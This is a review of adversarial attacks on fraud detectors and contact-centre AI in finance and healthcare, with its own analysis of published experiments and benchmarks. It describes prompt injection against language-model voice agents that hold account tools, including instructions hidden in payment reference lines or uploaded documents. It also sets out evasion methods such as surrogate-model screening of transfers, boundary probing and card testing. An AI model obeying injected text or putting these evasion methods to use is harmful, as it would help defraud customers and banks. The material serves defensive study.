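# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning fraud detection and contact-centre systems in finance and healthcare

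## Fraud detectors, contact-centre models and the ways they are attacked

Banks, insurers and health services use machine learning in fraud detection and in contact centres, the departments that handle customers' calls and messages, both of which criminals regularly encounter. Fraud detectors score payments, accounts and insurance claims for the likelihood of fraud. Contact-centre models recognise callers by voice, turn speech into text and increasingly answer customers, and some of those that answer customers can also act on accounts. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers make such models fail and what defenders can do about it.

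Much of the field's early work was on images, where an attacker can nudge thousands of pixels by amounts nobody can see. Payments are less obliging. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that a transaction cannot have a negative amount, and that much of a detector's input depends on the past use of the account, which an attacker cannot rewrite. They also give a sense of the stakes: global losses from payment fraud went from $9.84 billion in 2011 to $32.39 billion in 2020. (That is payment fraud of every kind, so it does not measure attacks on models.)

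### One payment through a fraud detector

Suppose someone sends €900 from a customer's account to a new payee late one evening. The bank first records the raw fields: amount, time, payee, device and network address. Whoever makes the payment chooses most of these. A thief with the customer's password can send less or wait until morning, but cannot change the age of the account.

The bank's software then computes aggregated features, which are inputs drawn from many transactions, such as the sum sent in the past 30 days or the ratio of this payment to the customer's usual one. The software uses them because a €900 payment can be routine on one account and suspicious on another. An attacker can influence these features only slowly and in part. Each new payment counts towards the next sum, but the attacker may not be able to see the account's earlier payments and cannot reverse a payment once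 it is made.

The model uses all of this to produce a score, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bank holds the payment if the score is at or above a threshold, say 0.80. Outsiders normally can't see the score or the threshold, but they can see whether the payment went through, which gives them some information about the model. Lunghi and colleagues describe a brute-force attack in which a fraudster compromises a number of cards and runs transactions on them to learn which ones get through. The bank will block some of the cards, but with enough of them the fraudster might still get past a detector that is not state of the art.

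A held payment goes to a human analyst, who looks at the account and perhaps rings the customer. Here the outsider's influence is of the old-fashioned sort: a convincing story, or a confederate who answers the phone. (The Fideuram fraud, which comes later, worked on people rather than on a model.)

The label, "fraud" or "legitimate", is often the last thing to enter the bank's records. An analyst may settle it within hours, or a customer may spot a strange payment on a statement weeks later. Unreported fraud usually stays in the data as a legitimate payment. The bank retrains the model on these labelled records from time to time because customers' spending habits change. A fraudster's payments can therefore become training examples, and the fraudster has some influence over their labels, at least when the same gang controls both the sending and receiving accounts and reports nothing.

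### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Fraud often makes up well under 1% of transactions. One widely used public dataset of European card payments from 2013 has 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, about 0.17%.

When fraud is rare, a detector can be almost perfectly accurate and still be useless. If 200 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. The figures below are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

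| Detector | Payments flagged | Frauds among them | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.80% |
| Lower threshold | 500 | 150 | 30% | 75% | 99.60% |
| Higher threshold | 120 | 100 | 83% | 50% | 99.88% |
| Lower threshold, after an attack hides 60 frauds | 440 | 90 | 20% | 45% | 99.54% |

The detector that catches 150 frauds has lower accuracy than the one that catches none. In the last row, the attack cuts recall from 75% to 45%, which a bank would notice immediately, but changes accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

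Precision and recall depend on where the bank sets its threshold. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers vary it across its whole range, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, called the PR-AUC. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the fraud rate, which is 0.002 in this example, so a PR-AUC of 0.4 can be much better than chance. Because the random score depends on the fraud rate, PR-AUC figures from datasets with different fraud rates are not comparable.

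The more familiar "AUC" is the area under a different curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, the share of legitimate payments that the model flags. When fraud is rare, this AUC can make a model look more useful than it is. At the lower threshold, the false positive rate is only 350 in 99,800, or 0.35%, yet seven in ten alerts are wrong.

Papers on attacks also report an attack success rate. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies on models that use tabular data, defines it as the share of altered inputs that the model gets wrong. The rate depends on which inputs the attacker starts from, so the denominator is always worth checking. If the attacker in the table starts only from the 150 frauds that the detector used to catch and hides 60 of them, the success rate is 40%. If the attacker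 starts from all 200 frauds, the 50 that the detector already missed also count as successes, and the same attack has a success rate of 55%.

### One call through a contact centre

When a customer rings the bank about a payment they don't recognise, a phone menu routes the call based on their first few key presses or spoken choices. The caller controls these inputs and can often falsify the phone number the bank sees.

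Speaker verification comes next. The system compares the caller's voice with the one the customer enrolled earlier, computes a similarity score, and accepts or rejects the caller by checking that score against a threshold, much as the fraud detector does. An anti-spoofing detector may run alongside it to decide whether the sound comes from a live person. The caller controls all of the sound, though the telephone network degrades it on the way.

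Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. The caller chooses the words and can also tamper with the audio. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an attack that slightly alters a recording so that the system transcribes it as any text the attacker chooses.

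The text goes to a language model, together with the operator's instructions and whatever account data the task requires. An outsider can attack the model by saying something on the call or, without being on the phone, by leaving text where the system will later fetch it, such as in the reference line of a payment or in an uploaded document. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that language models don't receive data and instructions through separate channels. They compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old method of inserting database commands through a web form.

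When a request requires action, the model calls an account tool to look up a balance, freeze a card or change an address. In a health service, the tools might book an appointment or open a record. The outsider cannot use these tools directly, and the harm a misled model can do depends mostly on which tools the operator has connected and what checks restrict their use. A human agent takes over the difficult calls, perhaps with an on-screen summary and a note that the caller has passed verification. The agent can be persuaded like anyone else, and may also rely on an earlier mistake, because a false "verified" note looks the same as a true one.

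### The classes of attack

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy dates from March 2025. It divides the field into predictive AI, which covers fraud detectors and speaker verification, and generative AI, which covers the language model in a voice agent, so a single phone call can involve both categories. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and gives them a separate index.

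Within each half, the taxonomy sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goal. Most fraudsters want an integrity violation, which is a wrong answer that benefits them. Some attackers instead target availability, for example by triggering so many false positives that the operator may turn the detector off. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its data. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker wants output that the operator has forbidden.

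In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. If a model *f* correctly classifies an input *x* as *y*, the attacker looks for an altered input *x′* such that *f(x′) ≠ y* and the distance between *x* and *x′* is below a small limit *ε*. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent payment that escapes detection because its amount is €101 instead of €100. They also explain why the distance limit works well for images but poorly for tables. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application alters only one field but makes the applicant a different kind of risk. For payments and claims, the attack's feasibility matters more, meaning that the altered record could exist and the attacker could produce it.

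In a *poisoning* attack, the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data to degrade the model generally, change its answer on a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, which is a pattern that triggers the wrong answer whenever it appears later. Lunghi and colleagues doubt that this is practical against payment-fraud detectors, because the training data is not available online and banks process so many transactions that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to add enough examples to affect the model.

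That argument is strong for attacks meant to wreck the whole model, but weaker for narrow ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning that targets one subpopulation, where the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the size of that group, not the whole dataset. The real incidents they list, including campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and a submission of doctored ransomware samples to the VirusTotal malware service, all relied on the operator continually updating the model with new data. Fraud detectors are also continually updated this way.

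*Model extraction* means sending queries to a model and using the answers to work out its structure or parameters. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker cannot make an exact copy but may be able to build a model that performs similarly. Attackers often build such a model as a step towards another attack.

For phone calls, *spoofing* means presenting a copied, converted or synthetic voice as a real person's. NIST's taxonomy has no separate entry for it. Its closest example is classed as evasion. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people to claim unemployment benefits. There is some reason to separate spoofing from evasion. A good voice clone works because it resembles the customer, which is what speaker verification checks for, whereas an evasion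 attack may exploit quirks of the model unrelated to resemblance.

*Prompt injection* is text or speech that a language model treats as an instruction although its operator never authorised it. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types or speaks to the system. In indirect injection, the instruction is in data that the model processes for someone else, who is often the person harmed. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that current defences do not fully protect against injection, and suggest that designers assume it will sometimes succeed and limit what the model can do when it does.

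### How much the attacker knows

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's training data, architecture and settings. Few outsiders know this much about a bank's model, but testers assume it because it shows the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues single out one version as important in finance and healthcare, in which the attacker knows which features the model computes and has data resembling its training data. A former employee might fit that description. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's threat-sharing body, gave white-box attacks less attention than the other two types in its own list of threats, *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024).

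One of a black-box attacker's two main options is to query the target repeatedly and adjust the input after each answer. This is easier if the system returns a score rather than only yes or no. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many are easy to send to an online service that accepts queries from anyone, but at a bank each query may be a real payment from a compromised account, and the attacker risks losing the account each time.

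Alternatively, the attacker can build a surrogate model, trained on the target's past outputs or on similar data from another source, and develop the attack on that. Because the surrogate is their own, they have full white-box knowledge of it. They then try the finished attack on the real target. It often works, which researchers call transferability, probably because different models trained for the same task learn overlapping boundaries between the classes. Dyrmishi and colleagues measure transferability as the share of inputs that fool the target, out of those that already fooled the surrogate. If 200 altered payments get past the surrogate and 80 of them also get past the bank's model, the transfer rate is 40%. The rate depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. Keeping the model secret therefore protects it less than a defender might hope.

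### An attack, or just a miss?

Every fraud detector misses some fraud, even when nobody is attacking it. In the table above, the lower threshold let 50 frauds through without any attack. An attacker shapes the input or the training data around the way the model works, for example by splitting one large transfer into several because the detector reacts to large ones. A thief who spends modestly only because they want a pair of shoes has not attacked the model, even if it misses the fraud.

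NIST similarly leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of its taxonomy. FS-ISAC included a wider range of problems, listing hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) and bias alongside deliberate attacks. That makes sense for a bank's risk register but would make the question here less clear.

It is hard for a bank to tell an attack from an ordinary miss, since a transaction record does not contain a motive. Attackers also don't need to be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. The equivalent in payments is what Lunghi and colleagues call mimicry, which means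 making fraud look like normal behaviour. Competent criminals have always done some of this. The distinction still matters because more and better data can fix a miss, while an attacker who is watching the model will respond to the fix.

### What "regulated" changes

Finance and healthcare operate under rules that a later section sets out. Three practical effects matter before then.

A missed fraud can empty a customer's account, and a false positive can stop a rent payment or delay a payment to a clinic. In a health service, a wrong answer may affect treatment.

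Firms must also be able to justify decisions to the customer or to a supervisor. This favours models whose reasoning people can follow, and it can mean telling a refused customer which factors counted, information that could also help an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues note a trade-off between explainability and robustness to attack, and regulated firms have less freedom than most in how they balance the two.

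Before a firm changes a model, it has to document the change, have someone other than the developer test it, and get it signed off. This process makes poisoning harder because a reviewer has a chance to notice that the latest batch of training data looks odd. It also delays fixes, so a new evasion trick may keep working until the firm approves the fix.

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, which adds attack examples with correct labels to the training data. It usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and Lunghi and colleagues warn that this loss may be unjustifiable when the threat is absent. In the example above, a defence that wrongly flagged one more in every thousand legitimate payments would delay about 100 more of them, in a batch that contained 200 frauds.

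## Evading a bank's transfer monitoring with a surrogate model

Adversarial training needs examples of attacks, and until 2020 hardly anyone had made any for bank transfers. Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, made them by simulating a thief who has taken over a customer's online banking and uses a surrogate model to choose transfers that the bank will let through. The experiment is dated, since its transfers are from 2012 to 2015 and banks have had years to replace the detectors. It is still the best place to start, because most later attacks are attempts to remove one of its assumptions.

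In *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues had already built a tool that mimicked customers to get past Banksealer, a detector in use at an Italian bank, and confirmed that the approach could work. Their attacker understood how Banksealer modelled customers, while the 2020 experiment also covered attackers who knew much less.

### Why image-style attacks fail on transfers

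In an image attack, software calculates how each pixel should change, and the attacker changes it directly. A thief can't directly change the features that a bank's model receives, because the bank's software computes them from the raw transfers the thief submits.

Suppose a customer has made 11 transfers in the past 30 days, averaging €120 and totalling €1,320. Eleven a month was the median among the more active customers in the experiment. A thief then sends €2,500 to a new payee. That single transfer raises the count to 12, the sum to €3,820 and the mean to about €318. An attack designed for images might return a sum of €3,820 and a mean of €150 as the best values for avoiding detection, but that combination would require about 25 transfers, and the account has made 12. The thief could lower the mean by sending some small transfers, but this would raise both the count and the sum.

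Carminati and colleagues tested attacks designed for image classifiers, assuming the attacker could, like an insider, write features directly into the bank's system. Two of the three methods evaded a neural network in more than 98% of cases. Only 16.1% of the altered frauds then evaded a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees), even though it was trained on the same data and features. The third method did worse against both models.

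### Screening transfers at home

The team therefore started instead from transfers the thief could actually make and calculated the features each one would produce.

The thief first trains a surrogate model on a bank's old transactions, then collects about a month of each victim's account history. The thief can vary only the amount and time of a transfer, because the money has to go to an account the gang controls. The thief combines each candidate transfer with the victim's history, computes the features and scores the result on the surrogate. If the surrogate flags the candidate, the thief drops it, and otherwise sends it for real. Because the features are computed from a valid transfer, they can't take values that no real transfer could produce.

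The attack requires a leaked dataset of bank transactions, the victim's transaction history and balance, and control of the victim's account. Malware or phishing can supply the last two. According to the paper, the dataset is probably the hardest to get because banks guard their data closely.

The researchers had two real datasets from the same banking group. The older covers 548,833 transactions by 53,243 customers in 2012 and 2013, and the newer covers 470,801 by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. Both had been cleaned of fraud, so the researchers and the bank's experts created synthetic frauds, modelled on phishing and malware cases, to train the detectors. The attacks took place in the February data.

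Four of the six detectors were standard models: a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost (a sequence of trees in which each corrects the ones before) and logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability). The "active learning" detector combined an anomaly detector with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback, and Banksealer was the deployed system. Each of the six flagged the 1% of transactions with the highest scores, about as many as the bank's staff could check.

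The thief had one of four levels of knowledge. Of the two black-box thieves, one had only the older dataset and had to guess at the features, while the other had the bank's actual training data. The grey-box thief had the older dataset but knew how the bank computed its features, and the white-box thief knew everything.

Finally, there were three theft plans: 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 victims, 10 of €10,000 from each of 160, or 5 of €15,000 from each of 320. Each plan involves 1,600 transfers. The total amounts are €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, so the paper's statement that they are equal is wrong.

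### What got through

The table gives the black-box results for the 20-, 10- and 5-transfer plans, in that order. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Evasion rate | Money taken (€m) | Share of attempted money taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63 / 60 / 62% | 0.65 / 2.72 / 8.08 | 28 / 34 / 48% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85 / 89 / 88% | 1.59 / 6.36 / 13.95 | 68 / 80 / 83% |
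| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80 / 84 / 87% | 1.27 / 5.11 / 13.38 | 54 / 64 / 80% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100 / 99 / 98% | 2.33 / 7.87 / 16.19 | 100 / 99 / 97% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54 / 71 / 84% | 0.34 / 2.33 / 11.77 | 15 / 29 / 70% |
| Banksealer | 11.5% | 95 / 81 / 75% | 2.14 / 5.72 / 11.67 | 92 / 71 / 69% |

The evasion rate covers only transfers that the thief sent. The surrogate had already ruled out between 30% and 50% of the planned ones.

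In the 20-transfer plan, the thief facing the random forest had an evasion rate of 63% but got only €0.65 million of the €2.34 million in attempted transfers, or 28%. The two percentages probably differ because the evasion rate is an average over victims. Suppose the thief sends 2 transfers from one account and both get through, then sends 18 from another and 3 get through. The average of the two rates is 58%, but only 5 of the 20 transfers succeeded. The last column is therefore a better guide to a bank's losses.

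The results also need to be compared with what each detector missed without an attack. Banksealer already missed 88.5% of the ordinary synthetic frauds. The researchers had kept the bank analysts' settings, which mostly penalised transactions involving foreign countries. Under attack, Banksealer let through between 69% and 92% of the money, which is alarming but is little evidence that the surrogate helped. The random forest is a much more convincing case, because it missed under 4% of ordinary frauds but let through 28% to 48% of the money under attack.

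The abstract gives an evasion rate of 60% to 100%, but some of the paper's results are lower. The black-box thief achieved 54% evasion against the active-learning detector in the 20-transfer plan, and 45% when the thief had the bank's training data. The grey-box thief achieved 52% against the random forest in the 10-transfer plan.

Those last two figures also show that partial knowledge, either of the bank's data or of its feature list, made no consistent difference. The white-box thief was never caught, but only because the thief's surrogate was the bank's own detector, so the thief gave up every transfer that the detector would have flagged. In the 5-transfer plan, this thief took €7.7 million past the random forest, slightly less than the black-box thief's €8.1 million.

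The black-box thief was less safe. The random forest flagged at least one transfer from between 68% and 93% of this thief's victims, depending on the plan, and Carminati and colleagues doubt that a criminal would accept that risk. They also acknowledge that real frauds might look different from the synthetic ones and that both datasets came from the same bank. The experiment therefore shows that an attack can carry over from one period to another, but not whether it would carry over between banks.

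### A test on a live system

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), all at Sony, attacked a system in commercial use. They first practised on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, treating the 300 rejected ones as frauds.

Off-the-shelf attack software failed every time, for a mundane reason. It stopped as soon as the fraud score fell below 0.5, but the detector's threshold was 0.192. With the right threshold the attacks always succeeded, although one method produced impossible values for 87% of the altered fields. The team then made the software correct such values, locked fields that an applicant can't change, such as age, and discouraged changes to fields that a human checker would look at. The attacks still succeeded every time. In one case it was enough to change the status of the applicant's current account, which took the score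 from 0.275 to 0.127. (Whether anybody could get away with misstating that to a bank is another matter.)

The researchers then built a surrogate for the live system, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, and submitted them. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted 6 of the 44 (13.6%) without human review. With so small a sample, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. Sony disclosed nothing about the system, so outsiders can't judge how good it was. Still, some of the attacks succeeded against a working detector, and the drop from 100% to 13.6% is a reason to discount laboratory success rates.

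### Attacks on features that nobody can set

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher transfer rate. They trained a logistic regression model on the 2013 European card dataset, then used full knowledge of the model to shift every feature of each fraud in the direction that best helped it evade detection. The model's recall fell from 92% to 56%. Of the 36 altered frauds that got past it, 34 also got past a random forest trained on the same data, a transfer rate of 94%.

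To protect customers, the publishers of that dataset replaced most of the original fields with 28 abstract features, each a mathematical blend of several originals. The attack changes every feature by about 2.2. A fraudster could easily change the amount this way, for example by paying €17.53 instead of €19.73. But cardholders never enter the other 28 features directly, and there may be no real payment that produces the required combination. *Foe for Fraud* therefore shows that two models trained on the same data can share a weakness, but provides little evidence about whether a criminal could exploit it.

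The 94% is also much higher than the 16.1% that Carminati and colleagues found when they transferred a similar attack from a neural network to a random forest. The data, models and size of the changes differed, so neither figure should be taken as the transfer rate for fraud detectors in general.

### Learning from approvals and declines

An attacker who uses a surrogate model does all the learning before the attack. The alternative is to learn during the attack, as in the brute-force card probing that Lunghi and colleagues described in 2023. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) built and tested an attack that learns this way. They argue that earlier attacks require too much of the criminal. Labelled fraud data is hard to get, and putting malware on a victim's phone is far more work than stealing a card. Many detectors also compute features from the history of the payment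 terminal, which a card thief doesn't control.

FRAUD-RLA uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward. The paper divides a payment *x* into three parts: *x_c*, which the fraudster controls, such as the amount; *x_k*, which the fraudster knows but can't change, such as details of the card; and *x_u*, which the fraudster neither knows nor controls, such as the card's earlier payments. The detector returns *f(x)* = 1 if it blocks the payment and 0 if it approves it, so the reward is 1 − *f(x)*. For each new card, the program takes *x_k* as input and draws values for *x_c* from a probability distribution, which it then adjusts according to the reward.

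Because every trial is a real attempt at fraud, the researchers measured the share of all trials that succeeded, including the poor early ones. The table compares FRAUD-RLA's results on synthetic card payments with those of the best mimicry attack, which had at least 1,000 genuine payments to copy from, while FRAUD-RLA had none.

| Detector | What the fraudster controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
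|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Every feature | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Only the payment; history unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | Every feature | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Only the payment; history unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

These averages include all earlier attempts, so they understate how much the program learned. In the top row, 15% of the first 300 attempts is 45 successes, and 37% of the first 1,000 is 370. The program therefore succeeded in about 46% of attempts 301 to 1,000 and, by the same arithmetic, in about 88% of the last 3,000. But 255 of its first 300 payments were blocked, and in this model the card is blocked along with the payment.

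The rows with unknown history are closer to what a card thief faces, and in them the attack worked far better against the neural network than against the random forest. After 4,000 attempts, its overall success rate was 97% against the neural network and 28% against the random forest, which missed 18% of frauds even without an attack. A bank comparing the two models on recall alone would not have seen this difference, because in ordinary testing the random forest had a recall of 82% and the neural network 81%. The contrast was weaker on the 2013 card data, where the attack often succeeded against the random forest too, but there the researchers had to pick at random which of the abstract features the fraudster controlled.

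Lunghi and colleagues say that FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to real systems. In their experiment, the fraudster gets an instant answer to each attempt and can keep trying at any speed. They also balanced the data, which made fraud far more common than it is in real life. As a defence, they are looking at detectors that rely more on features the fraudster can't see or control. The random forest's results with hidden history suggest that this could work, although the same features did not help the neural network.

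### How much one answer is worth

An approval or a decline reveals at most one bit of information, but an attacker can still learn a lot if attempts are easy to repeat. Suppose a detector blocks payments based only on whether they exceed an unknown limit between €0 and €3,200. An attacker who tries €1,600, then keeps trying the midpoint of the remaining range, finds the limit to within €50 after six answers. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) use this kind of halving on records with many features. They report success rates above 90% against a range of models, without seeing a score.

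The method assumes that a query doesn't affect the answers to later ones. But a bank adds an approved payment of €1,600 to the account's running totals, which changes the model's inputs for the next query. A decline is also ambiguous, because the card might have expired or the account might not have enough money.

Criminals who test cards exploit that last point. Card testing means making tiny or zero-value payments with stolen card details to find out which cards still work. Testers mostly want to learn about the card, and care about the fraud detector only when it gets in the way. *Protect yourself from card testing*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, explains that testers run scripts over long lists of cards and collect the issuing banks' responses. They often prefer saving a card on a website to paying with it, because the check normally doesn't appear on the cardholder's statement.

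A card tester can learn which field to correct from a decline message that identifies the expiry date as wrong, but not from a plain "declined". J.P. Morgan's *What is card testing?* advises merchants to keep such details out of error messages and warns that testers move to shops whose messages are more helpful.

During a wave of attacks in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day at the peak, a scale far beyond anything in the experiments. Card networks don't label card testing, so Stripe had to work out which past payments were tests before it could train a model on them. The academic studies mostly avoid this problem.

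In May 2025 Stripe announced a new model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe's earlier models had cut card testing by 80% over two years, and the new one raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by a relative 64%. The rate rose from 59% to 97%, according to *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, so the share of attacks missed fell from 41% to 3%.

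If the figures are right, the improvement is very large, but they are Stripe's own, come without a false positive rate, and can include only the attacks that Stripe eventually recognised. The model assesses each payment against recent activity involving the buyer, card, device and merchant, and a tester sees only a small part of that activity. This probably explains the gain, and it fits the FRAUD-RLA results.

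### What limits on attempts achieve

The simplest defence is to allow fewer tries. A three-digit security code has 1,000 possible values, so a tester who gets five guesses at a card has a 0.5% chance of finding the code, and one with unlimited guesses is certain to find it. The limit must count guesses at a card across all shops, or the tester can carry on at another one. Limits by network address are easier for a single merchant to set up, but Stripe warns that filters based on one such signal usually fail. It suggests combinations, such as letting the first payment from an address through and requiring a CAPTCHA for later ones over the next few hours. Limits can also affect honest businesses, since a company that repeatedly retries failed subscription payments can look like a card tester.

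In 2022 Stripe added dozens of limits on how fast anyone could send requests. These alone blocked nearly 40 million card tests that year, about two days' worth at the peak rate.

How well a limit on attempts works against an attacker who learns during the attack depends on the detector. In the synthetic tests, stopping a FRAUD-RLA fraudster after 300 attempts would hold the success rate to 15% or 24% if the bank used the random forest. If it used the neural network, at least 72% of those attempts would already have succeeded.

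Such limits would do little to stop a thief with a good surrogate model. The most profitable plan in the 2020 experiment needed at most five transfers per victim, and no sensible bank would block a customer for making five transfers in a month. A cap on amounts would hinder the thief more. So would a delay on the first large payment to a new payee, because all the stolen money went to accounts the victims had never paid before. These measures would also inconvenience honest customers when they paid a builder or put down a deposit on a flat.

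## Testing detectors with records that could exist: FraudBench

Published success rates for attacks on fraud detectors vary widely. Cartella and colleagues reported 100% on practice data but 13.6% on a live system. Part of the variation arises because some researchers let the attacker change only what a thief could change, while others let software alter every number in a record. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of data, models and tests) designed to measure how much this matters. It runs the same attack on the same model under different rules about which altered records count. On one dataset, the number of successful attacks ranged from about 4 to more than 2,800, depending on the rules.

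### An impossible loan

Lenders calculate the monthly instalment on a loan from the amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *n*:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month, this gives a monthly instalment of about 332.14. Suppose attack software lowers the loan to 9,500 to get a better score from the model, but leaves the instalment unchanged. The correct instalment is now 315.54, so the record describes a loan that can't exist. A lender whose system checks the instalment calculation would reject the application before it reached the model.

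Dyrmishi and colleagues list three requirements for a feasible attack. The attacker must leave alone any field they can't change, such as a date of birth. Each field must hold a permitted value, so a card can't be 90% Visa and 10% Mastercard. And the fields must be consistent with each other, as the loan and its instalment are. A record can meet all three requirements and still look strange to a human checker, for example if it combines a high income with no job, but FraudBench doesn't test for that.

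### Four versions of one attack

FraudBench's main attack is a white-box method called CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent). The software calculates how changing each field would affect the model's error, shifts all the fields slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats this ten times. A budget limits how far each field can end up from its original value. For numerical fields the limit is 0.1 standard deviations, so if loan amounts had a standard deviation of 9,000, a loan could change by at most 900.

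In the formulas below, *x′* is the altered record, Δ is the next change, and "Limit" brings any field that has exceeded the budget back within it.

| Test | What happens at each step | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | x′ ← Limit(x′ + Δ) | A |
| Filtered | As above; at the end, keep x′ only if G(x′) = 1 | B |
| Repair | x′ ← Repair(Limit(x′ + Δ)) | C1 |
| Repair and mask | x′ ← Repair(Limit(x′ + m ⊙ Δ)) | C2 |

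The checker *G* returns 1 if a record obeys all the rules and 0 otherwise. The repair depends on the dataset. For loans, it recalculates the instalment after every step, so the next step starts from a consistent loan. For card payments, it turns a mixture such as 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard back into plain Visa. The mask *m* has a 1 for each field the attacker can change and a 0 for the rest, so multiplying by it (⊙) cancels the forbidden changes. For example, a borrower can misstate their income or the purpose of the loan, but can't edit a credit bureau's records.

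Filtering therefore counts the valid records that an attack happens to produce by luck, while repair counts those it can produce when it tries.

### What the rules changed

Zeng and colleagues used four public datasets. One is the set of European card payments from 2013. IEEE-CIS has 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and Sparkov has about 1.3 million simulated card payments, 0.6% of them fraudulent. The last is from Lending Club, a US lending platform, and has about 1.34 million loans, 20% of which ended in default. The researchers included the loans, although default isn't fraud, because they wanted a dataset with many rules linking the fields.

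FraudBench tests a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of those two and a logistic regression. CAPGD works only on the neural network, because XGBoost's score changes in jumps and so has no slope for the attack to follow.

Each cell below gives the neural network's PR-AUC, followed by the number of feasible flips, both averaged over three runs. A flip is a record whose predicted class changes, and it is feasible if the altered record obeys every rule.

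| Dataset | No attack | Unrestricted | Filtered | Repair | Repair and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 / 3.7 | 0.306 / 3.7 | 0.105 / 2,071.0 | 0.105 / 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 / 0 | 0.433 / 0 | 0.079 / 93.7 | 0.412 / 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 / 0 | 0.626 / 0 | 0.440 / 17.0 | 0.501 / 13.0 |

The European card data served as a control. Its abstract features have no rules to break, and filtering changed nothing.

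On the Lending Club data, a tester who filtered the results would have found about four successful attacks and might have called the model safe. With repair and a mask, the same attack succeeded 2,832 times in a test set of roughly 26,800 loans.

The PR-AUC of 0.105 does not show this difference. With a default rate of 20%, a random ranking scores 0.20, and a ranking that puts every default below every repaid loan scores about 0.11. The attack had almost completely reversed the ranking in three of the four tests, so the score could not fall further.

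The filtered PR-AUCs are also less informative than they look. On IEEE-CIS, the filter rejected every altered record, yet the score was 0.433, the same as without an attack. If the invalid records had been removed, as Zeng and colleagues describe, there would have been nothing left to score, so the software presumably put the original records back. If so, a filtered PR-AUC mostly measures how the model performs without an attack.

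This weakens another of the paper's findings, that the choice of test can change which model looks best. To compare model types, the researchers used Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and keeps the helpful ones. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network came first in the unrestricted test (0.109, against 0.037 for XGBoost), while XGBoost came first after filtering (0.548 against 0.432). That may only mean that XGBoost is better without an attack and worse under an impossible one. The researchers didn't run Square Attack with repair or a mask, so a bank that uses XGBoost can't learn from FraudBench how its model would do against feasible attacks.

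### Why the mask helped in one case and hurt in another

Adding the mask raised the number of feasible Lending Club flips from 2,071 to 2,832, even though it took fields away from the attacker. With repair alone, 73.2% of flips were feasible, which implies a total of about 2,829. With the mask added, all 2,832 flips were feasible. The mask therefore hardly affected how often the attack fooled the model, but it stopped the attack from producing infeasible records, probably by freezing fields that the repair step didn't check. One feasibility rule, for example, is that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total.

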